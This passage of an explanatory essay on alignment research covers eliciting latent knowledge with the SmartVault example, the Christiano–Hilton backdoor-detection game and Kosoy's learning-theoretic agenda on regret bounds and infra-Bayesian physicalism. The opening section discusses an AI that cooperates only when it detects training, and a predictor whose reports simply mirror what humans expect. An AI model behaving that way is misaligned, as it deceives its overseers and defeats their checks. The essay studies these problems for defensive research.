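The defender's task is close to mechanistic anomaly detection, but the defender learns only that something is wrong. A reporter would have to tell the vault's owner whether the diamond was still there.

In the game, $f^*$ also gives the wrong answer on the trigger, whereas the SmartVault's predictor is right that the footage will show a diamond. The comparison works better if $f$ is the direct translator and $f^*$ is the human simulator, which agree except when someone has fooled the cameras. But then the trigger isn't random, because the vault's search tends to find the inputs on which the two disagree.

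Christiano, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the comparison that interests them most, with an AI that cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training. They find defences based on relearning unsatisfying here because a similar learning process produced the deceptive system. Likewise, relearning a human simulator from its own answers would probably produce another human simulator.

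Christiano, Hilton and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which examine how a model computes its answer, for example by checking the depth of the leaf an input reaches in a decision tree. These defences are hard to design even for simple logical formulas. In one example, every gate receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger doesn't look unusual. But rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. A defender may therefore need to find the right way to rewrite a model before looking for anything strange. Information from training could help, and Christiano and colleagues want to study games in which the defender knows more about how the function was produced.

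### What a regret bound promises

In Vanessa Kosoy's approach, developers choose the agent's prior, so they know from the start what kinds of hypotheses it can consider. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) updates a research programme she first described in 2018. The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, starting from AIXI, the agent that combines Solomonoff induction with a choice of actions.

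AIXI does as well as possible on average over its prior, but people need an agent that does well in the one world that exists. Kosoy therefore wants a guarantee for each environment $\mu$ in a class $\mathcal H$. The usual kind is a bound on regret, which is the difference between the reward that the best policy would have earned in $\mu$ and the reward that the agent earned:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\mu)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb E_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb E_{\mu,\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

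The agent can learn the class if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$ for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal H$. For example, suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and regret is at most $50\sqrt T$. The average regret per step is then at most 0.5 after 10,000 steps and 0.005 after 100 million.

### Why the class of all computable environments fails

No agent has such a bound for every computable environment, because some environments contain traps, mistakes the agent can't undo. For example, suppose that in world 1, pressing button A gives a reward of 1 at every later step and pressing button B gives 0 forever, and that in world 2 the rewards are swapped. If the agent presses A with probability $p$, its regret is about $(1-p)T$ in world 1 and $pT$ in world 2. At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, so the agent can't have low regret in both worlds. Solomonoff's method avoids this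 problem when it only predicts, since a wrong prediction doesn't change what happens next.

Learning can be slow even without traps. Suppose the agent earns rewards only after it enters an $n$-bit password, and it can try as often as it likes. The environment takes little more than $n$ bits to describe, but there are $2^n$ possible passwords, or about a trillion when $n = 40$. So regret can't, in general, grow only as a modest power of the amount of information the agent has to learn. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random noise rather than as structure an intelligent agent should be able to discover.

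Computation is another obstacle. Kosoy writes that even with limits on the resources of AIXI's programs, the agent is typically still far too slow.

Some priors allow fast learning, such as priors over small Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. But giving every situation its own state quickly becomes unmanageable, since 100 objects with two possible conditions each give $2^{100}$ states. These priors also usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and their learning guarantees still require a world without traps.

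Kosoy is looking for what she calls a frugal universal prior, which would:

- give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions;
- include models sophisticated enough for the real world;
- make it feasible to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis;
- allow a fast learning algorithm with a good regret bound, at least when there are no traps.

One of her candidates is a language that builds large decision processes from small ones. It can put independent parts side by side and connect processes that run on different timescales. An algorithm can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, even when the number of states is enormous.

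### When the real world isn't in the class

Any prior that an agent can use will leave out the real world, because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complicated. Learning theorists call this the nonrealizable case. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reinforcement learning for this case, which uses sets of probability distributions in place of single distributions.

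The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expectation over the set. Suppose it knows only that the chance of a theft is between 10% and 40%. A theft costs 1, and a guard who would prevent it costs 0.2. Without the guard, the expected loss could be as high as 0.4, so the agent hires the guard. It doesn't need to assign a probability to each value between 10% and 40%.

This lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A hypothesis about the diamond could be true without covering the weather or the thief's mind. A solution to ontology identification could then deal only with the parts that matter for the question.

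### Goals about things the agent can't observe

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the agent observes. People also care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. Kosoy calls this the problem of value ontology. Estimating the unseen quantity from observations and using the estimate as the reward averages over different possible worlds, but a regret bound is supposed to hold in each of them.

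Kosoy instead proposes "hidden rewards", in which an ontology is an incomplete world model with a set of states, a rule for what each state looks like, and limits on how the states can change. A hypothesis is a more detailed model and a map from its states to the ontology's states. The map must respect the ontology's rules, and the reward depends on the mapped state. The map therefore serves as the translation $\tau$, but the agent learns it as part of the hypothesis.

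This can make learning impossible even without traps. If two hypotheses predict the same observations but map them to different amounts of diamond, no experiment can show which is right. Kosoy hopes to extend an existing theory of partial monitoring, which classifies the possible regret bounds when an agent doesn't see its own reward.

She also looks for ontologies compatible with every possible stream of observations, because there is no reason to expect the world to follow rules that someone chose only to express a goal. This requirement doesn't guarantee the right translation, since AIXI-atomic met it and still tried to make diamonds in an imaginary universe.

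### Stating goals over computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, instead state a goal in terms of which computations the universe runs. The physical theory can then change without changing what the goal is about, so the goal doesn't need a separate map for each theory.

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all possible assignments $\gamma$ of outputs to programs. One assignment might give 0 for a certain program, and another might give 1. Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states $\Phi$, which might describe solid objects or quantum fields, and specifies a joint belief about $\gamma$ and the physical state.

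The bridge transform turns this into beliefs about pairs $(\gamma,\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the set of assignments that the facts of the physical world leave open. If every member of $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the universe has run that program, or "realised" it. The agent's loss $L(\gamma,\alpha)$ doesn't depend on $\Phi$, so the same loss works for every hypothesis.

For a program $R$ with two possible outputs, the idea is fairly simple. Let $\kappa_0$ be the distribution of physical states if $R$ outputs 0, and $\kappa_1$ the distribution if it outputs 1. If these are the same, nothing in the world depends on the output, so the world may not have run $R$. If they don't overlap, the physical state reveals the output. In general,

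$$\Pr(R\text{ is unrealised})\le 1-d(\kappa_0,\kappa_1),$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

### One goal under two theories of physics

Suppose $R$ simulates a small diamond crystal and outputs one bit about how it vibrates. The agent doesn't yet know the output. The agent's loss is 0 if the universe runs $R$ and 1 if it doesn't. A real crystal counts as running $R$ because it behaves as the simulation does, while a piece of glass vibrates in a way unrelated to $R$.

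In the first theory of physics, the stone has one variable, $c$, which equals $R$'s output if the stone is a real diamond and is a fair coin toss if it is glass.

The second theory has three particles, each in state 0 or 1, and no variable for the stone. In a real diamond, the number of 1s is even if $R$ outputs 0 and odd if it outputs 1, and all combinations that meet this condition are equally likely. So if $R$ outputs 0, the particles are in 000, 011, 101 or 110, each with a probability of 25%. In glass, all eight combinations are equally likely.

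| What is on the pedestal | $d$ with one variable | $d$ with three particles | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond with 80% probability, otherwise glass | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Glass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, $c$ matches the output of $R$ with 90% probability, because glass matches half the time by chance. The distributions are 90–10 and 10–90, so $d=0.8$. With three particles, the even combinations have a total probability of 90% or 10%, depending on the output, so $d$ is again 0.8.

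No single particle or pair of particles gives any information about $R$, so a reporter would need a translation rule, which is to count the 1s. The loss function stays the same, and nobody has to supply that rule. The agreement between the two theories extends beyond this example. Kosoy and Appel prove that a finer description gives the same facts about computations as a coarser one if programs affect the finer state only through the coarser state.

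A theory of physics must still correctly describe how the world depends on $R$, and someone has to write $R$. Kosoy and Appel work out a loss function for an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life, whose rules are known exactly. They expect the same method to work for diamonds, but they aren't sure what to do if the theory that defines diamond involves chance. They also note that a definition of diamond based on chemical properties and one based on molecular structure may agree in our universe but not in others.

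The vault's owner has a more serious problem in this example. A computer chip that runs $R$ also makes the output part of the physical world, so a thief could replace the crystal with the chip and leave the loss at 0. Simulating the room as well would make the goal harder to counterfeit, but a large enough computer could still satisfy it. This may be acceptable to someone who thinks a simulated person matters as much as any other, but it isn't what people usually mean by keeping a diamond safe.

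Whether the universe runs a program may also depend on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis already fixes the output of $R$, the bridge transform counts $R$ as realised. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may still be objective, because an agent's knowledge is itself part of the physical world, but leave the question for further work.

### A limit on what the agent can value

The bridge transform can show that the universe runs a program, but it can't rule out that the universe runs more programs at some finer level. As a result, the loss must never increase when more facts about computations become part of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Under it, destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and adding a world full of suffering can never make things worse overall.

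People clearly have preferences that violate monotonicity. Kosoy and Appel consider several explanations, including that humans don't reason as perfect physicalists and that something is wrong with the formalism. They argue that the practical damage might be small, since an AI system would rarely face a choice between destroying everything and something even worse. That seems a weak defence of a theory meant to guarantee good behaviour in unusual situations. Kosoy has since called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with the framework and reported a proposed solution.

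### Getting the goal from a person

Writing a program for everything people value would be hopeless, so Kosoy proposes that the AI system infer the goal. In "physicalist superimitation", the system identifies which of the computations the universe is running under each hypothesis are agents. It picks out the user by their close two-way interaction with the system, infers what the user is trying to achieve, and pursues that goal more capably than the user can.

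To infer a goal, the system looks for a utility function and beliefs that have a short description and make the user's behaviour nearly optimal. Any behaviour is optimal for someone whose only goal is to behave that way, but describing this goal takes as long as describing the behaviour, so it scores badly. Kosoy conjectured that, for an ideal agent with known beliefs, the goal would be essentially unique. The conjecture was false as she stated it, though other versions may be true.

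This would avoid the need for a reporter, because nobody asks the system a question in human terms. But it also removes a safeguard, because if the system infers the wrong goal, people can't ask it whether the diamond is safe and rely on the answer.

### The case for choosing the prior

Kosoy compares the role of theory in alignment to its role in cryptography. A proof that a design is aligned wouldn't make anyone certain, but people would then only need to check the proof's assumptions. She argues that experiments alone can't do this, because without a theory it is hard to tell whether their results will hold for larger systems or in new situations.

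Developers who choose an agent's prior know which class of hypotheses it uses without examining a trained network. This is an advantage over most of the narrower classes, but only if someone builds a capable agent this way.

Today's most capable AI systems are trained neural networks with no explicitly specified prior. Kosoy replies that deep learning may already amount to learning from a frugal universal prior, in which case studying how networks generalise could reveal that prior. She gives this work lower priority because many academics already do it and because breakthroughs could make AI more capable before it is safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda, however, makes it a research goal to understand how training and its inductive biases affect generalisation. Even if Kosoy is right, knowing which functions a network tends to learn wouldn't show where it represents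 the diamond's position.

Others object that humans don't have utility functions. Kosoy answers that people often recognise their own irrational behaviour as a mistake and change it, which suggests that the behaviour comes from limited information or computing power rather than from their values. She also argues that asking whether an AI system is aligned makes sense only if people have values that are at least roughly well defined. A rough definition can be enough, since physicists can usefully refer to the sun's centre of mass even though nobody can specify exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a reasonable defence of utility functions as an approximation, but it gives much less support to the stronger claim that human values are about computations.

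The most immediate difficulty is the lack of a practical algorithm. Kosoy accepts that most of the work lies ahead, though she says she hasn't met an obstacle that casts doubt on the whole programme. She plans to start with models that ignore computational limits, then limit them to a reasonable amount of memory, and finally to a reasonable amount of time. The 2021 paper on physicalism left regret bounds for future research.

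Researchers have made more progress on simpler problems. Kosoy has since announced *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, with Appel as first author, in which each model assigns a set of probability distributions to every decision. Another paper lets a learner give several labels at once when it can't settle on one. Kosoy has also proved regret bounds for a class of linear problems with imprecise probabilities. In an update to the 2023 agenda, she described the search for a suitable language for the frugal prior as "still very much open".
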